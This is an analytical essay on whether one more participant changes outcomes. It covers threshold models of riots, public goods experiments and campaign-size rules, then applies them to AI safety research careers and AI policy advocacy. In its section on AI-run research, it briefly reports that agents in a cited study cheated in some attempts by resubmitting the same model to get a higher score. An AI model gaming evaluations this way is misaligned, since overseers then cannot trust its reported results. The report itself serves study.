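Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Rioting is safer in a larger crowd, so each person has a joining point, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. Granovetter calls this a threshold, but it applies to one person, unlike the threshold for a petition. One person has a joining point of 0, another of 1, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, which brings in the second. Two rioters bring in the third, and eventually all 100 riot.

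If the person who needs one other rioter is replaced by somebody who needs two, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds share 99 members, yet the first produces 100 rioters and the second produces one. Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what the members of a crowd want from what the crowd does. The same model applies to strikes, voting and walking out of boring lectures.

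In the original crowd, nearly everyone affects the size of the riot through the people who join after them. If the person with a joining point of 40 had stayed at home, the riot would have stopped at 40 people, so that person's presence adds 60 rioters. These differences add up to 5,050 across all 100 people, although there are only 100 rioters, an average of one per person. The telescoping sum avoids this double counting because contributions are added one at a time and none causes another.

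Chains like this break easily. Suppose every joining point from 0 to 99 is equally common in a city, and crowds of 100 gather at random. Granovetter calculates that 37% of crowds will contain nobody willing to start a riot. Another 14% will contain one such person but nobody willing to join a lone rioter. Just over half of crowds will therefore produce at most one rioter.

The same thing can happen when joining points follow a normal distribution. With an average of 25, about six people riot if the standard deviation is slightly below 12.2, and nearly all 100 riot if it is slightly above.

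Real people are less predictable than this, and *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) finds that a little unpredictability makes a crowd less fragile. In its model, a person whose joining point is ten above the current number of rioters has about a 12% chance of joining at each step, instead of no chance. In simulated crowds of 100 at Granovetter's critical point, about a quarter of the riots spread to nearly everybody when people kept strictly to their joining points, and the rest stalled. With the added randomness, practically all spread to everybody within 25 steps.

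A missing participant matters less in this version because somebody else is likely to act early and fill the gap, which is a form of pre-emption. The outcome remained hard to predict in crowds of ten because fewer people could fill a gap. Neither model was fitted to a real crowd, so the two models show how one person could set off many others but not how often that happens.

### Early and late contributors

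Some projects have no critical mass. *A Theory of the Critical Mass* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) distinguishes projects in which each contribution adds less than the one before from projects in which each adds more. Its example is residents telephoning city hall about a pothole. Officials respond to the first few calls from a middle-class neighbourhood, but ignore callers from a poor one with little political influence until there are dozens.

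| Neighbourhood | Calls | Chance of repair afterwards | Average gain per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-class | 1st | 40% | 40 points |
| Middle-class | 2nd | 70% | 30 points |
| Middle-class | 6th | 90% | 2 points |
| Poor | 1st to 20th | 1% | 0.05 points |
| Poor | 21st to 40th | 10% | 0.45 points |
| Poor | 41st to 60th | 90% | 4 points |

When each contribution adds less than the one before, the first contributor does the most good directly but gives others less reason to contribute. If a neighbour would otherwise have made the first call but now doesn't, the caller has added nothing. In simulations by Oliver and colleagues, groups contributed up to 20–30% less in total when the keenest members gave first than when they gave last, because the less keen members saw little point in adding more.

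When each contribution adds more than the one before, early contributors make later contributions more worthwhile but achieve almost nothing directly, so usually nobody starts. Suppose a school closure would cost the owners of 1,000 homes $20 million in total, and a $100,000 legal campaign would certainly prevent it. Jones would lose $30,000 from the closure and has $10,000 to give. If he gives it first, the chance of saving the school rises by only 1.56 percentage points, which is worth $468 to him. But if his gift would lead others to give the remaining $90,000, he gains $20,000 after subtracting his contribution.

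The model assumes that Jones counts only his own losses. If he cared equally about all his neighbours, 1.56 percentage points of $20 million would be worth $312,000, and he should give the money even if nobody followed him. Much of the difficulty of starting such projects is therefore a free-rider problem. Unselfish people would face the inefficacy problem only if the early returns were far smaller than this.

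In many projects, contributions bring low returns at first, then high returns, then low returns again. A contribution makes the largest direct difference in the middle.

### Games with a target

Experimenters can set an exact threshold and watch what people do. In *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983) let each member of a small group choose whether to contribute a fixed sum. Everyone in the group received a benefit if enough members contributed. Groups that couldn't communicate fell short 35% of the time, and slightly over half of the successful ones had more contributors than they needed. Groups that could talk always succeeded. They worked out how many contributors they needed and named who would contribute.

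If a plan names exactly as many contributors as it needs, each of them is pivotal and knows it. This works less well in large groups. If each person has a 1% chance of failing to contribute, a plan that needs all ten of its contributors succeeds about 90% of the time, but one that needs all 600 succeeds only about once in 400 attempts. A large campaign therefore needs spare contributors, who protect it against dropouts but make it less likely that any one person is pivotal.

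In *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, Cadsby and Maynes (1999) tested whether refunding contributions helps groups reach a target. Ten students each received ten tokens per round and privately chose how many to put towards a target of 25, 50 or 75. If the group reached the target, every player received the same reward, including those who had given nothing. If it fell short, players lost their contributions in some games and got them back in others. Most groups played 25 rounds.

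Refunds helped most when the target was high or the reward was small. With a target of 50 and a reward of 7.5 tokens, two groups without refunds never succeeded and were giving almost nothing by the end. A group with refunds succeeded in seven rounds and gave an average of 49.2 tokens over the last five. With a target of 75, the three groups without refunds averaged about 2, 4 and 31 tokens over the last five rounds, while the four with refunds averaged between 66 and 76.

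Players with refunds still tried to leave others to give the last few tokens, and two of the four groups with refunds missed the target in each of the last five rounds. But their totals stayed close to the target, where an extra token is most likely to be pivotal. Without refunds, players who feared losing their tokens stopped giving, which left everyone else further from the target.

Each combination of rules had only a few groups, and their results varied widely. Two groups without refunds had the same target of 50 and reward of 30, but one succeeded 11 times and the other only once. The less successful group included two players who gave almost nothing throughout.

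In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) tested the idea outside the laboratory. They wrote to 3,000 households in Florida on behalf of a university research centre, asking each of six groups of 500 to help buy a $3,000 computer. They told each group that the centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the money, and promised half the groups refunds if their group didn't raise the rest. The two groups told 67% gave a total of $3,260, compared with $581 from the two told 10%. Refunds raised total giving by about a fifth by increasing the size of gifts, not the number of donors.

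People gave more when the target looked reachable, although some may also have taken the early money as a sign that the centre was a good cause. But no single gift determined whether any group's computer was bought. The four groups told that 10% or 33% of the money had already been raised fell short by more than $1,100 each. The other two groups each needed $1,000 and raised $1,485 and $1,775, so both would have reached the target without the largest single gift, which was $250. The centre kept extra money for other purposes, so surplus gifts still did some good.

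### When nobody knows the target

In the fishing village, no one knew exactly where the threshold was, so each fisher had some chance of causing the crash. That chance gives a fisher who cares about the whole village a reason to hold back, but it may not give one to a fisher who cares only about his own share.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested how much uncertainty makes cooperation fail in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe the design in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Each member of a group of ten could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid each member €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Members could propose a group total and pledge an amount beforehand, but the pledges were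 not binding. Ten groups played each version.

The table also shows what one more chip is worth when the group's total is already within the range of possible targets, assuming that every whole number in the range is equally likely to be the target.

| Target | Groups that avoided the loss | Value of one more chip to the buyer | Value to all ten members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 80% | €15.05 if pivotal, otherwise €0.05 | €150.50 if pivotal, otherwise €0.50 |
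| 145 to 155 | 40% | about €1.41 | about €14 |
| 140 to 160 | 0% | about €0.76 | about €7.60 |
| 135 to 165 | 0% | about €0.53 | about €5.30 |
| 100 to 200 | 0% | about €0.20 | about €2 |

A €1 chip is worth its price to a selfish buyer only in the narrowest uncertain range, which is also the only uncertain range where any groups succeeded. To the group as a whole, a chip is worth its price in every range. The standard reply therefore implies that an unselfish player should keep buying even when the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200. The game shows that uncertainty can destroy cooperation among self-interested people, but not that it makes contributions pointless.

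Uncertainty about the size of the loss harms cooperation much less than uncertainty about the threshold. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports that groups still cooperated when the size of the loss was uncertain, as long as they knew where the threshold was. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015) reports that, in a different game, every group succeeded when the target was known, and groups generally did worse when it was uncertain.

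Better information about a threshold can come too late to help much. Hurlstone and colleagues gave groups of six players ten rounds to reach a target that could be anything from $0 to $240. After five rounds, some groups learned that it was between $108 and $132, and others that it was between $84 and $156. Learning the narrower range increased cooperation and made disaster less likely, though not reliably, and learning the wider one didn't help.

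### Pledges that depend on other pledges

A conditional pledge commits someone to contribute only if enough others make the same commitment. Oliver and colleagues describe a version for the threatened school, in which homeowners agree to pay fixed amounts and get their money back if anyone fails to pay. A refund similarly makes a donation conditional on enough others giving, and the promise to hold the superintelligence march only if 100,000 people pledge to attend makes attendance conditional too.

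Suppose a project worth V succeeds if M people contribute, and contributing costs c. Let X be the number of other people who pledge. A pledge that binds only if there are at least M pledges is worth making if

V × P(X = M − 1) > c × P(X ≥ M − 1)

The left side is the usual expected difference. The right side is the expected cost, which is lower than c because the pledger pays only if the project goes ahead.

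Conditional pledges can make a large difference to an unpromising campaign. In the earlier campaign that needed 600 of its 1,000 members, contributing was worth about £46 to a member who forecast 300 other contributors, with a standard deviation of 100. If taking part cost £100 instead of taking a minute, that member should not contribute unconditionally. But a conditional pledge would be collected only if at least 599 others also pledged. The chance of that is about 0.14%, so the pledge's expected cost is about 14p, and the member should make it even if it won't influence anyone else. If others see the same advantage, the forecast improves.

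As with the march, people who pledge may still turn out to be surplus. They also have to keep their pledges. In the climate games that Hurlstone and colleagues review, players with an uncertain target pledged less than they had proposed for the group and then gave less than they had pledged, though those pledges weren't binding. Organizers also have to choose M, and if they set it below the real threshold, people may contribute to a project that fails anyway.

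### The 25% and 3.5% figures

Two findings seem to show how many people organizers need. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues studied ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. Members met in changing pairs and tried to agree on a name for a pictured face, earning money when their answers matched. After a group had settled on a name, the experimenters introduced people who always used a different one. These committed minorities generally failed to change the group's choice when they made up less than about 25% of the group, and succeeded when they were larger. In a group of 24, five people are 21% and six are 25%, so one more committed person could decide which name prevailed.

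An experiment with ten groups can't locate a tipping point very precisely, and the tipping point may differ for other norms. In the researchers' model, it is higher when people remember more of their past interactions. The players also had no reason to prefer one name to another. People who benefit from an existing norm, or believe in it, would probably be less willing to abandon it.

The "3.5% rule" comes from research on much larger groups. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government or win independence for a territory. Chenoweth later observed that none of these campaigns failed when at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at the peak. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020), Chenoweth acknowledged exceptions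 in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011, and treated the figure as a rule of thumb. Most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached 3.5%. The data did not include campaigns for a new law, so the rule is weak evidence about them.

Even a record with no failures would have been weak evidence of a threshold, because very few campaigns become so large. If 20 campaigns had passed 3.5% and all had succeeded, the true failure rate for campaigns of that size could still be as high as 14%. At that rate, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 20 attempts.

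A campaign may also be large partly because it was already succeeding. In Granovetter's model, people join once enough others have, and many people will join a protest only when the government already looks likely to fall. A campaign that reached 3.5% another way, such as through one very well-advertised march, might not be as likely to succeed.

A person deciding whether to join needs to know how much one more participant raises the chance of success. Suppose that in a country of 10 million people, this chance rises evenly from 30% with 100,000 participants to 70% with 500,000. Each additional participant raises the chance by one in a million, whether the campaign has 200,000 people or 400,000. Someone who mistook 3.5% of the population, or 350,000 people, for a threshold might stay home at 200,000 because the target looked out of reach, and at 400,000 because the campaign had already passed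 it.

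## Could one more researcher decide whether AI is made safe in time?

Nobody knows how much AI safety research would be enough, or whether any amount would be. On the threshold view, advanced AI goes well only if researchers finish a certain body of work, and AI companies adopt it, before somebody builds a system too powerful to correct. One more researcher then makes a difference only if the work would otherwise have come slightly too late. On the graded view, each useful result makes a catastrophe a little less likely, so most competent researchers do some good.

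The two pictures can give the same expected difference when nobody knows where the threshold lies, but on the threshold picture any particular researcher will almost certainly not have changed the outcome.

### One hard problem or many

The graded picture fits a field with many separate problems. Cotton-Barratt argues in *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) that such fields have logarithmic returns, meaning each doubling of total effort adds roughly the same benefit. The evidence includes drug approvals, the history of research, and experience curves, which relate an industry's costs to how much it has already produced. AI safety lacks the long records that these areas have.

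The theoretical argument assumes that some problems are ten, a hundred or a thousand times as hard as others, and that the hard ones are worth no more on average than the easy ones. If people solve the easiest problems first, each new batch brings a similar benefit but takes several times as much work as the last. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. The easiest takes one unit of work and the hardest takes about 125. Researchers who start with the easiest solve 49 problems with 200 units of work, 80 with 1,000 units and 94 with 2,000. If they can't tell which are easy and divide their effort equally among all the unsolved problems, they solve 16, 58 and 81 with the same amounts of work.

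This argument fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others. In that case, Cotton-Barratt recommends treating the field as a single problem with a threshold. Progress on the smaller questions within such a problem may be a poor guide to how close the whole problem is to being solved, because one question can contain nearly all the difficulty.

Some recent progress on AI safety looks graded. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that found training methods to partly fix ten separate failures in small language models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests. But a catastrophe might come from a failure that nobody has learned to measure, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare failures have no benchmark for agents to work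 on. A company could greatly reduce all ten failures and still lose control of its system through an eleventh. The work therefore supports the graded picture for the failures of present models, but it is little evidence about whether one hard problem remains for systems more capable than the people overseeing them.

### A threshold somewhere between 100 and 100,000

*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* offers a simple model of the threshold picture. A certain amount of work solves the problem completely, and anything less achieves nothing. If people don't know even roughly how much is needed, they can treat every doubling within a plausible range as equally likely to contain the threshold. When the range runs from x to y and people do z units of work before the deadline,

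chance of success = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

and

chance that one more unit is pivotal ≈ 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x))

where ln is the natural logarithm.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that making advanced AI safe needs somewhere between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely, and that people will do 5,000. The chance of success is then about 57%. One more researcher-year adds about 1 in 34,500, or 1/(5,000 × ln 1,000). That is roughly a quarter of the average for the first 5,000, which is about 1 in 8,800. Early work adds more per researcher-year, since going from 100 to 1,000 adds 33 percentage points and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds the same for ten times the work.

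The figure of 5,000 is fairly close to what one count of the field implies. *Safety Research & Resources* lists about 600 full-time technical researchers and about 500 people working on governance and policy in 2025, with the technical group growing by 21% a year. Similar counts for 2022 were about 300 in technical research and 100 in governance and policy. If the technical field had grown by 21% every year since 2010, it would have done about 3,300 researcher-years of work by the end of 2025 and would reach about 4,900 by the end of 2027.

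But these counts cover only organizations that call their work AI safety, and miss many people in universities and large companies. The careers advice organization 80,000 Hours estimates that several thousand people work on major risks from AI. If the true total by the deadline were 15,000 researcher-years instead of 5,000, one more would add only about 1 in 104,000 to the chance that AI is made safe in time.

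Moving the ends of the range changes the result fairly little. If the threshold lies between 1,000 and 1 million researcher-years, the chance of success falls from 57% to 23%, but one more researcher-year still raises it by 1 in 34,500, because the top of the range is still 1,000 times the bottom. Extending the original range up to 10 million reduces the increase to 1 in 57,600. The increase drops to zero only if people can rule out a threshold near 5,000, for example because they know the problem needs at least 20,000. One more researcher would then be like a customer of Richard's T-shirt business, too far from the threshold to make a difference.

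People can also learn from failure. If 4,000 researcher-years have gone by without success, every threshold below 4,000 is ruled out, and the chance that the 5,001st is pivotal rises to about 1 in 16,100. This assumes that researchers would recognize a solution. In AI safety they might not, because a training method could be good enough for a future system without anybody being able to tell. The original figure would then apply. A failed attempt may also mean either that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard. Wu (2026) considers this ambiguity in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, where somebody tries out approaches without knowing how hard the problem is.

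The model assumes the problem has a solution. If there is only a 50% chance that research could solve it at all, every chance given above halves.

At the growth rate above, the field would have about 880 technical researchers in 2027, who together would do a researcher-year of work every ten hours. One extra researcher-year would therefore decide whether AI is made safe in time if the others would have finished up to ten hours too late. This is very unlikely, and the model gives the exact probability.

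### The logistic success curve

In the model above, each doubling of the work adds the same ten percentage points, however likely success was beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, thinks this is often untrue of difficult projects. In MIRI's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to advise a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods. The head of the project has little interest in security. Amber says that even raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable.

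Coral answers that good advice multiplies a project's odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against a project are 1,000,000 to 1, advice that improves the odds fivefold brings them to 200,000 to 1, and the project will still almost certainly fail. A project with a 15% chance would benefit much more from help.

| Chance of success at first | After the odds improve fivefold | Gain in percentage points |
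|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 200,000 | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 47% | 32 |
| 50% | 83% | 33 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 |

On a graph of the chance of success against the logarithm of the odds, this gives an S-shaped logistic curve. If p is the chance of success, a small improvement in the odds raises it by

p × (1 − p) × (proportional improvement in the odds)

The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0099 when p is 1%, so the same contribution changes p about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%.

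How much one researcher can add depends heavily on the starting chance of success. In the illustration with 5,000 researcher-years, one more improves the odds of success by about 0.012%. If the chance of success were 1% instead of 57%, the same improvement in the odds would raise that chance by only about 1 in 860,000. A very optimistic researcher who puts the chance at 99% would expect the same small gain, because the gain is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, and this is 0.0099 at both 1% and 99%.

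But few people can be sure where on the curve they are. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that the probability of success is 1%, and a 10% chance that it is 50%. About three-quarters of the expected difference her work makes then comes from the second possibility. So she has some reason to choose projects that would be useful in that case.

This is easy to confuse with a mistake Coral warns against. Amber suggests assuming that Coral is wrong, since otherwise Amber can't win. Coral replies that someone who makes a habit of this will soon be planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. The researcher in the example avoids the mistake as long as she keeps giving the second possibility a 10% chance. If her plan also needs a friendly government and an easy technical problem, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance of all three is 1 in 1,000.

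The logistic curve doesn't show how much one person changes the odds, and Yudkowsky offers it as a common pattern without measuring it. It is mainly useful here as a warning against assuming that an hour of work is worth as much to a hopeless project as to a promising one.

### Estimates in microdooms

Some people in the field measure a career's effect in *microdooms*. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. Three rough models, all for a field of 350 people, give these results:

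| Assumptions | Microdooms averted by one career |
|---|---|
| A field of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, with logarithmic returns | 49 |
| Growing from 350 to 10,000 people would cut the risk by 10 points, in equal steps | 10 |
| The 350 already cut the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of the good | 31 for the median person, 286 on average |

The figure of 286 is 10% divided by 350, so it is the average effect of people already in the field, not the expected difference one more would make. It is also nine times the median, because a few people do most of the good in that model. A newcomer can't assume she is as likely to be one of them as someone already in the field.

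Updating the size of the field lowers the first estimate considerably. With 1,100 people instead of 350, the same formula gives 16 microdooms, and with 3,300 it gives 5. The result depends much less on the ideal size of the field. Raising the ideal size from 100,000 to 10 million would lower the original 49 microdooms only to about 35.

The most important input, how much the whole field could reduce the risk, also has the least evidence. If a field of 100,000 people would cut the risk by 2 percentage points instead of 20, each estimate from the first model would fall by nine-tenths. Nobody has measured that reduction, so the estimates are useful for seeing what follows from a guess about it. The three models don't confirm one another, because they all start from such guesses.

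How quickly returns diminish is also a guess. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* quotes the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as treating returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, which means that doubling total spending halves the value of another dollar. In 2021 Open Philanthropy used a gentler curve for GiveWell, which recommends charities. On that curve, doubling total spending reduces the value of another dollar by about 23%. If safety research followed the gentler curve, one more researcher-year would be worth about 63% of the average instead of a quarter. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* points out that some work has constant returns. For example, each dollar spent clearing a huge pile of rubbish removes about the same amount, however much is already gone. Research is rarely like that, though running a standard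 safety test on every new model might be.

### Duplicated, replaceable and unused work

Estimates like these usually assume that a new researcher adds a full researcher-year of useful work. There are several reasons to doubt this, and they don't all require the same correction.

A logarithmic curve already accounts for teams unknowingly doing the same experiment, since this duplication is one reason returns fall. The threshold of 100 to 100,000 researcher-years is also a guess at how much research it would take, including wasted effort. Subtracting duplicated work would therefore count it twice, unless the new researcher is more likely than others to repeat what someone else is doing.

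Replacement, as in the case of George the chemist, needs a separate correction. The training programme MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, about 600 people reached a late stage of selection for the empirical track alone in the summer 2026 cohort. Many of those it turned away could presumably have done useful research. If a fellow does 20% more good than the next applicant would have done, taking the place makes an expected difference of only a sixth of the fellow's total contribution.

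It can be more than that if the other applicant then does safety work elsewhere. A shortage of mentors seems to limit this programme more than a shortage of willing people, so a researcher who becomes a mentor may add more than one who becomes a fellow.

Laboratories may also ignore the results. In the dialogue about drones, Coral expects a secure version of a new kind of system to take at least 50% longer to develop than a careless one, or two years longer if that is less. The head of the project is worried about competitors, so he won't accept advice that slows him down. An adviser appointed by investors would have to win an argument over every precaution, so MIRI recommends having someone with a talent for security among the founders.

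Suppose that in the illustration there is only a 30% chance that AI companies would adopt a solution. One more researcher-year then adds about 1 in 115,000 to the chance of a safe outcome. Raising the chance of adoption from 30% to 31% adds about 0.57 percentage points, about the same as 650 researcher-years. Persuading companies may be hard, but somebody with a real chance of doing so may make a much larger expected difference than another researcher whose papers no company uses.

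The most serious objection is that safety work can bring dangerous AI closer. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* quotes a speaker discussing the view that early concern about AI risk helped lead to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, and so sped up AI progress. The speaker doesn't claim that this view is right or that the effect was clearly bad. Safety research can have the same effect more directly, because a method that makes a model follow its instructions reliably also makes it a better product.

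A small acceleration is enough to cancel the benefit. If about 880 other researchers together do a researcher-year of work every ten hours, and one more researcher's year of work brings the deadline forward by more than ten hours, the field loses more research than she adds. The acceleration from most individual projects is probably impossible to estimate. Still, the comparison suggests avoiding work whose main effect is to make models more capable, even when it has some use for safety.

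Combining some of these corrections gives a rough estimate. Suppose someone else would have done half of the new researcher's work, companies have a 50% chance of adopting a solution, and the risk of catastrophe without one is 20%. One researcher-year then averts about 1.4 microdooms, if it doesn't speed up dangerous AI at all. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving more than 11,000 lives in expectation. The chance is far smaller than 1 in 34,500, but still much greater than a typical American voter's chance of deciding a presidential election.

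### When AI does the research

Agents can now do part of the work. Chen and colleagues used agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, which read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and built on one another's results. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computer that trained the models, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

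The contest was uneven because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' score is also somewhat too high because it was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues then compared 30 new runs started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference to performance, which is more troubling for a would-be researcher than the contest result.

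Agents seem to be worse at deciding what is worth doing when they have no benchmark to guide them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Most models did little better than guessing. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either group had given a considered opinion. The sample is also small, so the 60% could easily be off by ten points.

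Other tests find a similar weakness. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) paired experiments from published papers with copies containing a deliberate flaw. Claude Opus 5 picked the sounder version 77.9% of the time, but models often changed their answer when the order was reversed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 research proposals by six models with papers that researchers published later. Expert reviewers who didn't know which were which rated the models' proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success.

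Whether automation raises or lowers the value of one more person depends on what that person does. Suppose agents do the equivalent of 45,000 researcher-years before the deadline, bringing the total in the illustration to 50,000. The chance of success rises from 57% to 90%, but one more human researcher-year adds only 1 in 345,000 to that chance, a tenth as much as before. The person could make up for this by getting agents to do ten researcher-years of useful work that they would not otherwise have done.

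Suppose that success needs two separate bodies of research, one that agents can do and one that depends on human judgement. Each follows the original model, with 5,000 researcher-years of human work. A researcher-year spent on the second is pivotal only if the first also succeeds, so it adds about 1 in 61,000 to the chance of overall success. If agents raise the first's chance of success from 57% to 90%, the same researcher-year adds about 1 in 38,000, an increase of nearly 60%. Automation makes the human researcher more valuable here because the research she doesn't work on is less likely to fail.

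The 2026 evidence suggests that training models to do better on existing safety tests belongs to the first part, while finding failures that have no test yet, judging which proposals deserve months of work, and watching the agents themselves belong to the second. The agents need watching because Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. This division may not last. The best model in Baig and colleagues' test already agreed with the researchers 69% of the time on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

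### An earlier deadline

During 2026, forecasters came to expect AI to overtake human researchers much sooner. In the spring, the forecasting group AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little in August. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They added that companies are not on track to align such a system, meaning to make it reliably do what people intend.

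Their main new evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was below 4% even in the forecasting model with the most aggressive settings. So the deadline may be near, and forecasts of it can be badly wrong. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, but also notes that there are many sceptics.

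An earlier deadline makes each year of work more valuable but leaves fewer years to work. Suppose researchers have done 4,000 researcher-years of work by the end of 2026 without success, the field keeps growing by 21% a year, and the threshold is still equally likely to lie in any doubling between 4,000 and 100,000 researcher-years.

| | Deadline at the end of 2027 | Deadline at the end of 2030 |
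|---|---|---|
| Total research by the deadline | 4,900 researcher-years | 8,800 researcher-years |
| Chance of success in time | 6% | 24% |
| Gain from one more researcher-year | 1 in 15,800 | 1 in 28,300 |
| Gain from one more person working until the deadline | 1 in 15,800 | 1 in 7,100 |

With the earlier deadline, each researcher-year is worth about 1.8 times as much, because the field will have completed fewer of them. But a new researcher has one year to contribute instead of four, so the expected difference they make by joining falls by more than half. The logistic curve would make the drop larger, because a 6% chance of success is further than a 24% chance from 50%, where the curve is steepest.

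The change is greatest for people who aren't ready yet. If the two deadlines are equally likely, someone who can start in January 2027 adds about 1 in 9,800 to the chance of success. Someone who needs a year's training first can contribute no work if the deadline comes in 2027 and three years' work if it comes in 2030, so they add about 1 in 18,900 on average. A student who would finish a doctorate in 2031 adds nothing on either forecast, and has reason to finish only if the deadline could be even later or the degree would be useful for something else.

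## Could one more supporter change AI policy?

Someone who can't finish a doctorate before the deadline can still call a legislator this week. Many campaigners want laws that would make AI companies test their systems more carefully or slow down. These laws could also give researchers more time. A campaign usually faces several thresholds, including some that are public and others that nobody knows.

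### Counting votes and guessing at pressure

Constitutions and parliamentary rules set the formal thresholds. If every member votes, a bill needs 218 of the 435 votes in the US House of Representatives and a simple majority in the 100-member Senate, although most bills first need 60 senators to end debate. Overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. Party leaders count votes in advance, so they often know roughly how many more they need.

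It can be less obvious which formal threshold applies. If the president would sign a bill, the 218th vote in the House can decide whether it becomes law. If he would veto it, that vote makes no difference unless another 72 representatives also support the bill.

A treaty can specify how many countries must ratify it before it takes effect, but which countries ratify it may matter more than how many. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on the scale of AI training, which inspectors would verify by tracking AI chips. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that such a ban has to include all the major powers, because otherwise development would continue in the countries outside it. On that view, fifty ratifications would not be enough if either the United States or China stayed out.

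Informal thresholds are much harder to find. A company's leaders may change course when enough of their staff object, and a government may act when enough voters complain or enough other governments act first. No rule sets these numbers, and the leaders themselves may not know them.

### From one volunteer to a safer outcome

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a bill turns on one member's vote, and a 1 in 500 chance that a volunteer's effort wins that vote. Suppose also that the law would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. With these invented numbers, the volunteer reduces the risk by

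2% × 1/500 × 0.1% = 4 × 10^−8

If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, this is equivalent to saving about 320 lives in expectation. That is 0.04 microdooms, compared with the earlier estimate of 1.4 for a researcher-year. If the effort took a week and the volunteer could do equally useful work 50 weeks a year, the yearly total would be 2 microdooms.

The 1 in 500 has to be the chance of winning the member over when the vote is that close. Party leaders and lobbyists put most of their effort into undecided members in close votes, so a volunteer may have less influence when it would matter. The bill must also clear its other thresholds. If a bill that passes the House has only a 50% chance of getting through the Senate and past the president, the 320 lives become 160.

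Halving any one of the three inputs halves the result, but some inputs could be wrong by much more than others.

### Do calls and letters move legislators?

The best evidence comes from state legislatures. Bergan (2015) describes a 2011 experiment in Michigan, where campaigners wanted a law requiring schools to have anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill and put those who agreed straight through to their legislator. Bergan and a colleague, Rick Cole, randomly chose which legislators would receive calls, aiming for 22, 33 or 65 each. Legislators assigned calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those in the control group.

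With 22 calls per legislator, the effect averages about half a percentage point per call, or a 1 in 200 chance of gaining a vote. But legislators who received more calls were no more likely to support the bill. The first few calls may have produced the whole effect, in which case a 23rd would have added nothing. The experiment was too small to detect modest differences between the groups, but its results are a reason to call a legislator whom nobody else has called.

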